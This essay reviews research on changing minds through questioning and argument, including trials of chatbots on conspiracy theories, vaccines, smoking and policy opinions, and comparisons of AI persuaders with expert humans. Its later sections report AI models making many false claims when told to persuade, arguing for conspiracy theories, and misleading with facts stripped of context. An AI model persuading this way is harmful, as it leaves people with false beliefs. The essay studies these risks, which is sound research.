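Street epistemology is a way of talking to people about how they reached a belief and whether that method is reliable. (Epistemology is the philosophical study of knowledge.) The philosopher Peter Boghossian set it out in his 2014 book *A Manual for Creating Atheists*, so he originally intended the method to lead people to atheism. Its practitioners nevertheless say they aim to explore beliefs, not debate them.

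A conversation with the parent might go like this. The interviewer asks how sure the parent is, from 0 to 100, that the vaccine causes autism, and the parent says 90. The interviewer asks for the main reason, and the parent describes a friend's son who stopped talking a few weeks after the injection. "If he would have stopped talking at that age anyway," the interviewer asks, "what would have looked different?" The parent thinks about it and says it might have looked the same, and the interviewer asks again how sure the parent is, from 0 to 100.

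The question about the boy's age contains most of an argument, although the interviewer hasn't cited any studies or said the parent is wrong. A person who knew nothing about autism would not have thought to ask it.

Street epistemology had only anecdotes in its favour until Meyer and colleagues tested some of its techniques in April 2024. They recruited 2,036 Americans and asked them all how far they agreed, from 0 to 10, with seven conspiracy theories. One was that drug companies had pressured the US Food and Drug Administration into keeping natural cures from the public. They then randomly assigned three-quarters of the participants to the conspiracy part of the study. Those in this part who agreed with at least one theory did one of three tasks, again chosen at random:

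- talk to a chatbot called Chip, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4
- write down their reservations about the theory
- write down their reasons for believing it

The other quarter of participants saw ordinary claims about food, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Those who agreed with a claim wrote down their reservations about it. Everyone who did a task then rated their claim again.

Chip asked one question at a time and gave no facts or opinions. It first established exactly what the person believed, then asked whether the belief mattered to them and how they came to hold it. Next it asked about their reservations and how they would view evidence against the belief, and gently challenged their assumptions. It ended with a summary that highlighted where the person had seemed willing to reconsider. One participant, who thought someone had murdered Jeffrey Epstein to protect his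 criminal network, told Chip that undeniable proof would change their mind. Another, who believed in the hidden cures, couldn't think of anything that might count against that belief.

Agreement fell in all four groups. The regression in Meyer and colleagues' appendix, applied to a participant of average age, education and background, gives these rough estimates:

| Task | Approximate fall on the 0 to 10 scale |
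|---|---|
| Talk to Chip about a conspiracy theory | 0.4 |
| Write reservations about a conspiracy theory | 0.7 |
| Write reasons for a conspiracy theory | 0.4 |
| Write reservations about a food claim | 0.4 |

On a 0 to 100 scale, that would be a fall of about 4 to 7 points. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant (p-values ran from 0.074 to 0.915), so there is no sign that Chip did better than an empty text box, or that conspiracy theories are harder to change than beliefs about food.

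Meyer and colleagues found no significant change in belief among the third of participants most inclined to see conspiracies in general, whichever task they did, and they warn that reflection might even strengthen such people's beliefs. They also found no significant change among people who said it was extremely important to them that their view was accurate. They suspect that these people really meant that they were sure they were right.

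Meyer and colleagues also aimed the experiment at people with some doubts rather than the most certain believers. They targeted agreement ratings of 6 to 9 and excluded full agreement, although their methods section gives the range as 6 to 10. When someone agreed with several theories, the researchers picked the one rated closest to 8.

A bigger problem is that every group did a reflection task, so nobody knows how far agreement would have fallen without one. Some fall was likely, because the experimenters chose claims that people had just rated highly. Suppose the average rating across everyone is 4, the chosen claims average 8, and people's ratings on two occasions have a correlation of 0.9. The chosen claims should then average 7.6 the second time, a tenth of the way back towards 4. That fall of 0.4, without any treatment, is about the same as Chip's.

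Drift could explain some of the other results. People who wrote down reasons *for* their theory came to believe it less, whereas arguing for one side usually strengthens belief in it. And someone who sees conspiracies everywhere probably rates most of these theories highly every time, so their second rating is less likely to be lower. The reflection may still have had an effect, because writing down reasons may have made some people notice how few they had. But with no untreated group, the study can't separate the two explanations. Participants also gave their second rating straight after the task, so any real change might have been gone by the next day.

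### Chatbots that ask and chatbots that tell

Other trials of questioning chatbots have had better comparison groups. *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper, reports two preregistered experiments with 5,000 people on divisive American policies. An AI system held a Socratic dialogue with participants, which here meant prompting them to spell out the arguments for their position. In the first experiment, people with extreme positions on gun regulation related to mental health became more moderate than those who did a reflective writing task or had an AI correct their grammar. In the second, people with extreme views on abortion, handguns and voter ID also became more moderate than a grammar-correction group, and gave more to causes associated with the other party.

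These results suggest that a conversation can sometimes do more than writing alone, a difference that Meyer and colleagues could not detect. But the effects were concentrated among people who had not been very confident to begin with, and only some of the effects lasted a month. Text analysis suggested that people had considered more perspectives, but it did not suggest that their arguments had improved. Neither experiment included an AI that argued back.

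He and colleagues came closer to that comparison. They randomly assigned 229 smokers to one of two chatbots, both using lines the researchers had written in advance. One used motivational interviewing, asking people about their reasons for quitting and what had helped them in the past, then reflecting their answers back to them. The other confronted smokers. If someone said they only smoked socially, so it couldn't be doing much harm, the chatbot answered with facts about the risks and told them how to quit.

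The table shows average scores after two sessions. The d values are calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, and a plus sign means the result favours the questioning chatbot.

| Outcome | Questioning | Confronting | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to quit (0 to 10) | 6.26 | 5.91 | +0.12 |
| Confidence in resisting cigarettes (5-point scale) | 2.74 | 2.82 | −0.09 |
| How empathetic the chatbot seemed (5-point scale) | 3.59 | 2.94 | +0.64 |
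| Satisfaction with the conversation (5-point scale) | 3.85 | 3.41 | +0.56 |

People liked the questioning chatbot much more, but they were hardly any more inclined to quit. Canvassers found something similar when they added good listening to a story about an immigrant. Intention to quit did rise more between the first and second sessions in the questioning group (0.55 points against 0.22), which hints that questions help, but that analysis was exploratory. The sample was large enough to detect only medium-sized effects, so the trial could have missed a small advantage for either approach.

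Participants were mostly students who smoked about five cigarettes a day, and few of them can have had an entrenched belief that smoking was safe. In interviews with 16 of them, those who had used the questioning chatbot were more likely to value the chance to reflect, while those who had used the confronting one were more likely to value its facts. Nearly all the interviewees said that facts they hadn't known motivated them, and many wanted more. An earlier trial, *Can chatbots help to motivate smoking cessation?* (He, Basar and colleagues, 2022), compared a motivational interviewing chatbot with a neutral one among 153 smokers and found no significant difference.

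Ali and colleagues had a newer chatbot, which composed its own replies, talk to 106 smokers for about 19 minutes each. A week later, the smokers' average confidence that they could quit had risen from 2.8 to 4.5 out of 10. They also rated quitting as slightly more important (5.7 to 6.1), but they were not significantly readier to do it. By an automated count, 98% of what the chatbot said followed the method, and 59% of the smokers' relevant remarks were change talk, compared with 53% in a set of good human sessions.

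But the trial had no comparison group, and Ali and colleagues chose these 106 people from 159 mainly because their confidence was low. Their scores would probably have risen anyway, just as the conspiracy ratings would have fallen. Participants were also paid and may have wanted to please the researchers. The trial shows that a chatbot can do motivational interviewing competently, but it is weak evidence that this changes anyone's mind.

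A chatbot told to use motivational interviewing won't necessarily ask mostly questions. Sehgal and colleagues randomly assigned 915 Americans who had never been screened for colorectal cancer to one of four conditions: a chatbot told to use motivational interviewing, a single AI-written message, a leaflet by experts, or an unrelated story. Compared with the story, the chatbot raised people's intention to take a stool test by 13.8 points on a 100-point scale, the single message by 12.9 and the leaflet by 7.5. The two AI conditions did not differ significantly, but the trial was not precise enough to show that they worked equally well.

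On average, this chatbot wrote about 1,226 words and the person talking to it wrote 88. It taught people something in 65% of its turns and invited them to take another perspective in about 1%. Their own reasoning was not the main thing that raised their intentions.

The pattern was similar in conversations about vaccines. Sehgal and colleagues cite a trial in which talking to a chatbot for three minutes about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cancer, did no better than reading a factsheet for the same time. In *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials (2025)*, parents' intentions to get their children this vaccine were higher where the chatbots had shared more knowledge and given more affirmation, and lower where they had done more active listening. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may well do more active listening with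 a parent who arrives with more worries.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) also found that facts mattered. An AI that argued against conspiracy theories lost much of its effect only when it had to do without evidence and reasoning. But that version still told people that their theory was false, so it was arguing poorly rather than asking questions. None of these trials took beliefs that people were sure of and compared a chatbot like Chip with one that argues with evidence.

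### Doubt and accuracy

Mahjabin and Baten measured intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong, rather than change in any one belief. Their AI taught people about humility and used Socratic questions to get them to apply it to situations of their own. Half of the 400 participants instead had an unrelated conversation of the same length. On a 7-point scale, humility rose by 0.19 points more in the group taught about it (a standardized effect of 0.46), and the difference was just as large two weeks later.

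Participants rated their own humility soon after an AI had explained why humility is good, so some of them may have just learned which answers were expected. Even if they became humbler, that would not make their beliefs more accurate. A humbler parent might be less sure that the measles vaccine causes autism, but also less sure that measles is dangerous.

Meyer and colleagues found that reflection lowered agreement with ordinary claims about as much as with conspiracy theories. If these drops were real, the main difficulty is that reflection could weaken true beliefs as well as false ones, which the researchers acknowledge. They also warn that someone could use such a chatbot to weaken true beliefs on purpose.

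Some arithmetic shows when general doubt would help. A common way to score beliefs is to square the gap between a person's confidence and the truth (1 if a claim is true, 0 if false), then average over all their beliefs. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 80% sure of ten claims, eight of them true, scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The table compares that person with one who is just as sure but right only half the time.

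| Confidence | Eight of ten claims true | Five of ten claims true |
|---|---|---|
| 80% in every claim | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 70% in every claim | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 80% in the true claims, 50% in the false ones | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Lowering confidence in every claim equally helps an overconfident person but slightly harms someone whose confidence was already about right. It makes neither person better at telling which claims are true. Lowering confidence only in the false claims improves both people's scores far more, but a questioner can't do that by asking the same questions about every claim.

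A question can be more selective if it points to a particular flaw. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 210 people who judged whether statements were logically valid. Some got an AI explanation of what was wrong or right with the reasoning, some got the explanation turned into a question, and some got no help. For the parent's reasoning, the explanation might be that a symptom appearing after an injection doesn't prove that the injection caused it. The question would be, "If a symptom appears after an injection, does it follow that the injection caused it?" People who got questions were better at spotting logically flawed statements than either other group.

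Unlike the other experiments here, this one had right answers, so it could show that questions improved people's judgment and did not just make them doubtful. Questions also worked better than telling people the same thing, which is some of the best evidence for elicitation. But the AI had to analyse the reasoning and have an explanation before it could ask a question, and an AI that got the analysis wrong could mislead people with the same technique. Microsoft's design guidance *AI-framed questioning* recommends the technique to developers but warns that measures against relying too much on AI can backfire, and tells them to test it with their own users.

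People can also spot a bad argument without finding out whether its conclusion is true. Another parent may trust the vaccine only because a neighbour's child had it and was fine. If asked whether one healthy child shows that a vaccine is safe, that parent would have to say no. That correct answer could make them trust a safe vaccine less, unless someone then told them about the studies.

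## Detailed factual argument from AI systems

A doctor is not well placed to tell the parent about the vaccine studies, because an appointment lasts only a few minutes and the doctor may never have heard of the blog post or court case that the parent finds most convincing. An AI system trained on a large share of what people have published can usually answer whatever the parent brings up, and can continue for as long as the parent wants to talk.

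Influential theories hold that conspiracy beliefs meet psychological needs and so resist counterevidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suggested that earlier attempts to change them may instead have failed because the counterevidence wasn't compelling enough and didn't address each believer's own reasons.

### Arguing with people who believe conspiracy theories

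The researchers asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had persuaded them, and to rate their belief from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then tried to rebut each person's evidence over three rounds of conversation, after which people rated their belief again. A control group talked to the AI about an unrelated topic.

The conversations reduced belief by about 20% of its starting level, so someone who began at 80 would typically end at about 64, still inclined to believe the theory. The effect lasted at least two months and appeared even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered also fell. This is some of the best evidence against the claim that argument doesn't change firm beliefs, because the AI argued openly against things people believed and the study had a proper control group.

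In June 2026, *Science* issued an editorial expression of concern over mistakes in the published data. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the analysis did not apply the screening rules as the paper described them, and that an error in the merging code had added stray rows to the public data. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the researchers had reported the problems to the journal themselves.

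Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. After screening, the two experiments had 748 and 1,346 people. The main analyses covered the 2,044 who had rated their belief both before and after the conversation, and the fall in belief was still about 20%. Brendan Nyhan, whose 2010 paper made the backfire effect famous, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments at Dartmouth College.

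### What made the conversations work

People might have changed their minds because they thought a machine would be neutral, not because its evidence was good. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a preregistered experiment with 955 people, tested whether the same message would work if it seemed to come from a human. According to the summary by Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, the AI's evidence still weakened belief when people thought they were talking to a human expert. The experiment doesn't show that a real expert would have done as well, since an AI found the evidence and wrote the messages.

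In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested eight versions of the dialogue on 1,297 people. The AI lost much of its effect without evidence and reasoning, while most of the other changes made little difference. The facts therefore seem to have been necessary. But an AI that can't use facts may also argue worse in other ways. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) makes this point about a similar experiment on voters.

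PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes a meta-analysis by Stasielowicz in which messages that examined a conspiracy theory's dates, timelines and numbers worked better than general encouragement to be sceptical. Offering another explanation for the events could also help.

The conversations have also weakened beliefs closely tied to identity. *Human-AI dialogue research*, by Rand, Pennycook and Costello, lists a paper of theirs in which short dialogues reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories, which prejudice may help to sustain. For *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. In one version, the AI fact-checked each person's claim using information tailored to that claim. In another, it also tailored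 its arguments to the person's values. Both versions reduced confidence in the claim more than simply saying it was incorrect, with no significant difference between them. The strongest deniers changed their views the most, though they also had the most room to change.

### Conspiracy theories with few known facts

If an AI changes people's minds mainly through facts, it should struggle when few facts are available. Costello and colleagues tested this within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Almost nothing was public about the motives of Trump's attacker, and people knew a little more about the Kirk assassination. People who held a conspiracy theory about the attack talked to an AI that argued against the theory, talked to an AI about something else, or read a list of the known facts.

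The table shows how many more points, on a 0 to 100 scale, people's belief in their own theories fell when the AI argued with them.

| Attack | People in the experiment | Compared with an unrelated chat | Compared with the list of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, 2024 | 472 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Kirk, 2025 | 1,042 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

The AI still reduced conspiracy belief, though apparently by less than it had for older theories. The average rating across the study's measures of conspiracy belief was about 64, so a fall of 7 points is about 11%, roughly half the fall in the 2024 study. People who already felt sure lowered their belief about as much as other people did after the attack on Trump, and somewhat more than others did after the attack on Kirk.

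The AI also changed its approach when it had little evidence. Compared with conversations about older theories, a smaller share of its sentences about the Trump attack used logic and evidence (down 9.7 percentage points). Larger shares urged caution while so much was unknown (up 7.2 points), recommended credible sources (up 6.2) and asked questions, such as what evidence would count against the person's suspicion (up 5.2). The study shows that an AI can weaken a belief without much counterevidence, and that conversation can add to the effect of a list of facts. It can't show which approaches helped, because the researchers didn't assign them at random.

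Evidence that the benefit spread to later events was mixed. Two months after the first attack on Trump, police found another gunman on his property. People who had argued with the AI about the first attack had about half the odds of saying that the truth about the second would be hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, a similar follow-up about a Michigan church shooting found no significant difference (−0.5 points, p = 0.75), although belief in general conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower among those who had argued with the AI.

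### When a leaflet does as well

Chatbots aren't always more persuasive than a page of text. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,297 parents whose children, as far as they knew, had not had the HPV vaccine to government leaflets, one of two chatbots or nothing. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and were given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. One wrote in its usual style, and the other wrote no more than three sentences at a time. Parents spent at least three minutes reading or chatting, then rated how likely they were to vaccinate their child within a year.

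| What parents saw | Approximate length in words | Immediate effect (d) | Effect after 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government leaflet | 589 to 680 | 0.53 | Modest |
| Chatbot, usual style | 821 | 0.48 | None detected |
| Chatbot, short messages | 373 | 0.33 | None detected |

No version increased the number of parents who said their child had been vaccinated. The leaflet's initial lead over the chatbot with the usual style was too small to mean much, but the leaflet's effect lasted longer. Sacha Altay and colleagues reported a similar result for genetically modified food in 2022, when a chatbot did no better than a list of the same arguments.

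One possible explanation is that people's reasons for skipping a vaccine are common enough for a good leaflet to answer most of them, whereas a conspiracy theorist may rely on one photograph or one witness that no leaflet will mention. If that is right, conversation should help most with unusual beliefs and with people who have done a lot of their own reading. A leaflet might be enough for the parent who fears the MMR vaccine, since the autism claim is very well known, but conversation could help more if the parent has unusual reasons for believing it.

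### Facts against stories and listening

These experiments mostly tested the difference between an AI that argued and one that didn't. To find out whether facts work better than other methods, researchers have to give the same AI different instructions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI for an average of nine minutes, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each AI conversation.

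| Prompt | What the AI had to do | Effect compared with the basic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Give many facts and pieces of evidence | +2.3 points |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and tell compelling stories | At most +1.4 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | At most +1.4 |
| Debate | Use techniques from debates in the British Parliament | At most +1.4 |
| Mega | Choose freely among all the methods | At most +1.4 |
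| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the opinion to the person's own values | Worse |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | Worse |

The information prompt moved people 10.60 points, and the basic prompt moved them 8.34. The best of the other prompts beat the basic one by 1.4 points, so storytelling trailed information by at least 0.9. These gaps are modest, but their order is the opposite of what people commonly expect. Deep canvassing may still have moved people a good deal, since it did worse only in comparison with an AI that was already persuasive.

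Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Prompts that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions.

That doesn't prove each claim adds 0.30 points. The researchers randomly assigned prompts, not the number of claims, and a prompt that produces more facts may also make an AI sound more confident or better organized. The correlation between claims and persuasion was also uncertain because there were only eight prompts to compare. The estimate was 0.76, with a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.99.

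Other results fit the idea that a conversation persuades by supplying a lot of relevant material. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and between 36% and 42% of their effect remained a month later. Giving the AI personal details about its listener, such as their age, politics or reasons for their opinion, added only 0.43 points on average. This small gain may not count against the theory that arguments have to fit each believer's own reasons, because an AI can respond to whatever someone says during a conversation, even without these details.

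### More claims, more false claims

Hackenburg and colleagues also had another AI check 466,769 of the claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The AI rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the methods that made an AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had the information prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt, and fewer than 10 without it. If we round these to 25 and 10, each conversation had about 16 accurate claims and 9 inaccurate ones with the prompt, and about 8 accurate claims and 2 inaccurate ones without it.

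So people got more true information and much more false information. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded them, because when the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model told to keep producing facts may make false claims because it runs out of facts it knows.

The 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive moved people's views by an average of 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. An AI trained only to persuade could therefore leave people with many false beliefs, even when arguing for a true conclusion.

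### Different models, different prompts

Facts were not the best approach for every model. Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with 19,145 people on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. The first used the same information prompt, and in the second the AI always argued against the person's existing view. The table shows how many more people in every 100 took the AI's side than in a placebo group, not points on an agreement scale.

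| Model | Basic prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

On average across the models, the information prompt made no difference. The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with the uncertainty in these estimates. The drop for GPT-5 is much larger, and the older GPT-4.1 had also dropped, from 17.1 to 12.7.

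Chen and colleagues then had an AI rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with how far people moved. Suggesting something to do, such as signing a petition, had the strongest positive association, and openly rebutting the person had the strongest negative one. Rebuttal may annoy people, or people's resistance may have caused the rebuttals, since an AI has more to rebut when someone keeps disagreeing. It would be easier to tell if the researchers had assigned the strategies at random.

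These results weaken the claim that more facts always persuade better. They don't support using stories or listening instead, which the experiments didn't test. On the immigration question, every model in the first experiment moved more people than a short campaign video did. The models moved an average of 20 people in every 100, while the video moved 13 or 14.

### AI against expert human persuaders

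Comparing prompts shows how an AI persuades best, but not whether it can do something that people can't. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems given the information prompt with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Each listener discussed one of ten British policy questions and wasn't told whether they were talking to a person.

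The human experts were skilled and had incentives to do well. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The selected laypeople were the best of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and half of them had held at least 10,000 canvassing conversations.

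| Human persuader | Shift in listeners' agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 returning debaters in two four-hour sessions, in which the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they made 54% more factual claims and moved listeners 9.7 points, but the improvement in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI still moved listeners 4.1 points more than they did.

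The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write messages of about the debaters' length, at about their speed. Before this change, the debaters had written about 54 words per message in 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. With the limits in place, the AI's lead was 0.0 points (plausible range −1.7 to 1.6), and its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned dropped by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, almost twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them.

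This suggests that the AI won because it could say more, not because it was better at choosing words or reading people. But the number of claims doesn't explain everything. The coached debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation than before, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The slowed AI made more than twice that many and only tied with them. Perhaps a skilled debater makes each claim more persuasive, or perhaps extra claims matter less once the main points have been made. The experiment limited length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more.

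The human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. The persuaders chose their own methods, so this is weaker evidence than random assignment would give, but it comes from humans and not from an AI imitating them.

Facts also persuaded people to donate money. In another experiment, listeners decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence per person, and an AI that described what donations achieve increased them by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

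Most of the change in opinions faded too. Five to ten months later, among people who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. That left 14% of the AI's effect, much less than the conspiracy study might suggest. People may keep a new view of a conspiracy theory longer than a new view of a policy because they will hear others argue about the policy again. Nobody has tested that explanation directly.

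### Whether human arguers run short of facts

The AI experiments suggest that when arguments in older studies moved people only slightly, much of the shortfall was due to the arguer, who didn't know enough relevant facts or couldn't produce them quickly enough. Most of those studies tested short messages, and the listener's motives may explain less of the weak results than it was natural to assume.

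Bayes' rule shows how the number of facts could matter even to a rational listener. Suppose the parent is 90% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, and each fact the doctor mentions is two-thirds as likely to come up if the vaccine is dangerous as if it is safe. One fact lowers the odds of danger from 9 to 1 down to 6 to 1, so the parent should still be 86% sure. Ten independent facts lower them to 9 × (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.16 to 1, and the parent should be only 13.5% sure. A doctor who stops after one fact might conclude that argument won't change the parent's mind, even though the parent's belief has changed as much as one weak fact justifies.

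A large supply of facts can apparently change beliefs without an AI persuader's conversational skill. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) notes that earlier fact-based treatments had failed to bring Republicans' beliefs about elections into line with the evidence. It reports that a high volume of accurate and balanced information produced a substantial and lasting increase in their confidence in US elections.

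However, the ten facts in the example have to be true and independent. Ten findings from the same study provide little more evidence than one. An AI instructed to persuade will also pick only the facts that help its side, and a listener who knows this should give them less weight.

People don't seem to make these adjustments very well. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship (r = 0.05) with whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that AI systems can raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. So the evidence supports the narrower conclusion that human arguers run short of relevant claims. Whether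 hearing many claims brings someone closer to the truth depends on who supplies them.

### Assigned topics and borrowed stories

The experiments may also be weak evidence about entrenched beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues paid volunteers to discuss assigned political questions. Someone with a mild opinion on a transport policy may never have heard the case against it, so a few good facts can change their view a lot. That wouldn't show that facts can persuade a person whose friends, history and sense of self all depend on a belief. In the 2026 study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

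The conspiracy experiments partly answer this objection, because people chose their own theories and even those with deeply entrenched beliefs shifted their views. Among the people in the 2026 study who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human. But a conspiracy theory about a distant assassination may be important to someone without being central to their life. The parent has made decisions about a child because of a belief about vaccines, and giving up that belief would mean accepting that those decisions were mistakes.

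The comparison with stories and deep canvassing has a different weakness. An AI has no personal experiences, so an AI prompted to tell stories has to invent experiences or borrow someone else's. A canvasser at the door can talk about their own family, and the voter can see that the canvasser means it. Deep canvassing also aims mainly to reduce prejudice towards a group of people, and an AI using the method has done this, but Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions on hundreds of policies. Even the professional canvassers in the 2026 study had to type to strangers and couldn't paste in prepared text.

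This objection is reasonable, but the canvassing experiments give it little support, since neither good listening nor a first-hand story proved essential. Canvassing's effects of about 2 points can't be compared directly with an AI's 10, because canvassers spoke to voters who hadn't asked for a visit and researchers measured the results a week or more later. A fair test would have canvassers with real stories and an AI with good evidence talk to the same people about a belief those people were sure of, then check their views months later.

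Such a test would also have to count the people who refuse to talk. In the HPV trial, 72 of the 648 parents assigned to a chatbot opened the survey but never gave a final answer, compared with 9 of the 325 assigned to the leaflet. Those parents were being paid, and the conversation lasted only about three minutes.

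## What an AI's successful argument leaves behind

Suppose a parent talks to an AI for half an hour and goes from 90% to 40% sure that a vaccine causes autism. In most experiments on AI persuasion, that would count as a success. But the AI might have been just as persuasive arguing for something false. The parent may be no better at judging the next claim, and may still not vaccinate the child. And outside an experiment, the parent might never have had the conversation.

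### Whether the new belief is true

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues tested whether an AI that can talk people out of false beliefs can also talk people into them. They ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then talked to an AI instructed to argue either for or against it. A fact-check in the first three experiments rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

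The table shows how many points average belief moved, and what share of the AI's claims were false when it argued for the theory.

| AI | Argued for the theory | Argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
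| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o moved people about as far towards a theory as away from it, and the other three models showed no consistent advantage for either side. Large changes of mind were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The experiments had no untreated group, but in earlier ones like them, people who talked to an AI about something else barely changed their beliefs.

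Finding an AI's case convincing is therefore weak evidence that its conclusion is true. Suppose the parent would be convinced 70% of the time, whether the AI argues for something true or something false. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't affect what the parent believes. The parent needs some other reason to trust the AI, such as knowing that its developer has stopped it from arguing for falsehoods.

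Developers can partly achieve this. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it argued against the theories about as effectively as before but lost nearly two-thirds of its effect when arguing for them. This was partly because in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for a theory, it didn't, and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for a theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, mostly by citing suggestive facts without their context. So an AI can mislead people even if nearly everything it tells them is accurate. A fourth model in the last experiment, GPT-5.2, mostly ignored the instruction to promote theories and argued against them, and people's belief fell by 14 points.

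Corrections also worked. After the first experiment, people who had heard the case for a theory were told that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, which left it 5.8 points lower than before the experiment. But this correction came immediately, and someone misled outside an experiment may never get one.

People did not seem to hold the misleading arguments against the AI. In the first experiment, trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a 7-point scale among people who heard the case for their theory, and by 0.37 among those who heard the case against it. The misleading AI's arguments were also rated stronger and less familiar than those of the AI that argued against the theories. This may be because people had chosen theories they half believed, so an AI that argued against a theory was contradicting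 the person who chose it. The second experiment found a similar pattern, but a pooled analysis of all four experiments found the opposite, so this result is less certain than the changes in belief.

All these people were unsure to begin with, and people with firm beliefs might be harder to mislead. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They asked people questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers, and had an AI argue for one of them. The AI was more persuasive when it argued for the right answer, but only among people who were already very confident in their own answer. These very confident people were therefore harder to talk round when they were right than when they were wrong. That is encouraging, but being sure about a physics puzzle is very different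 from having an entrenched belief about vaccines.

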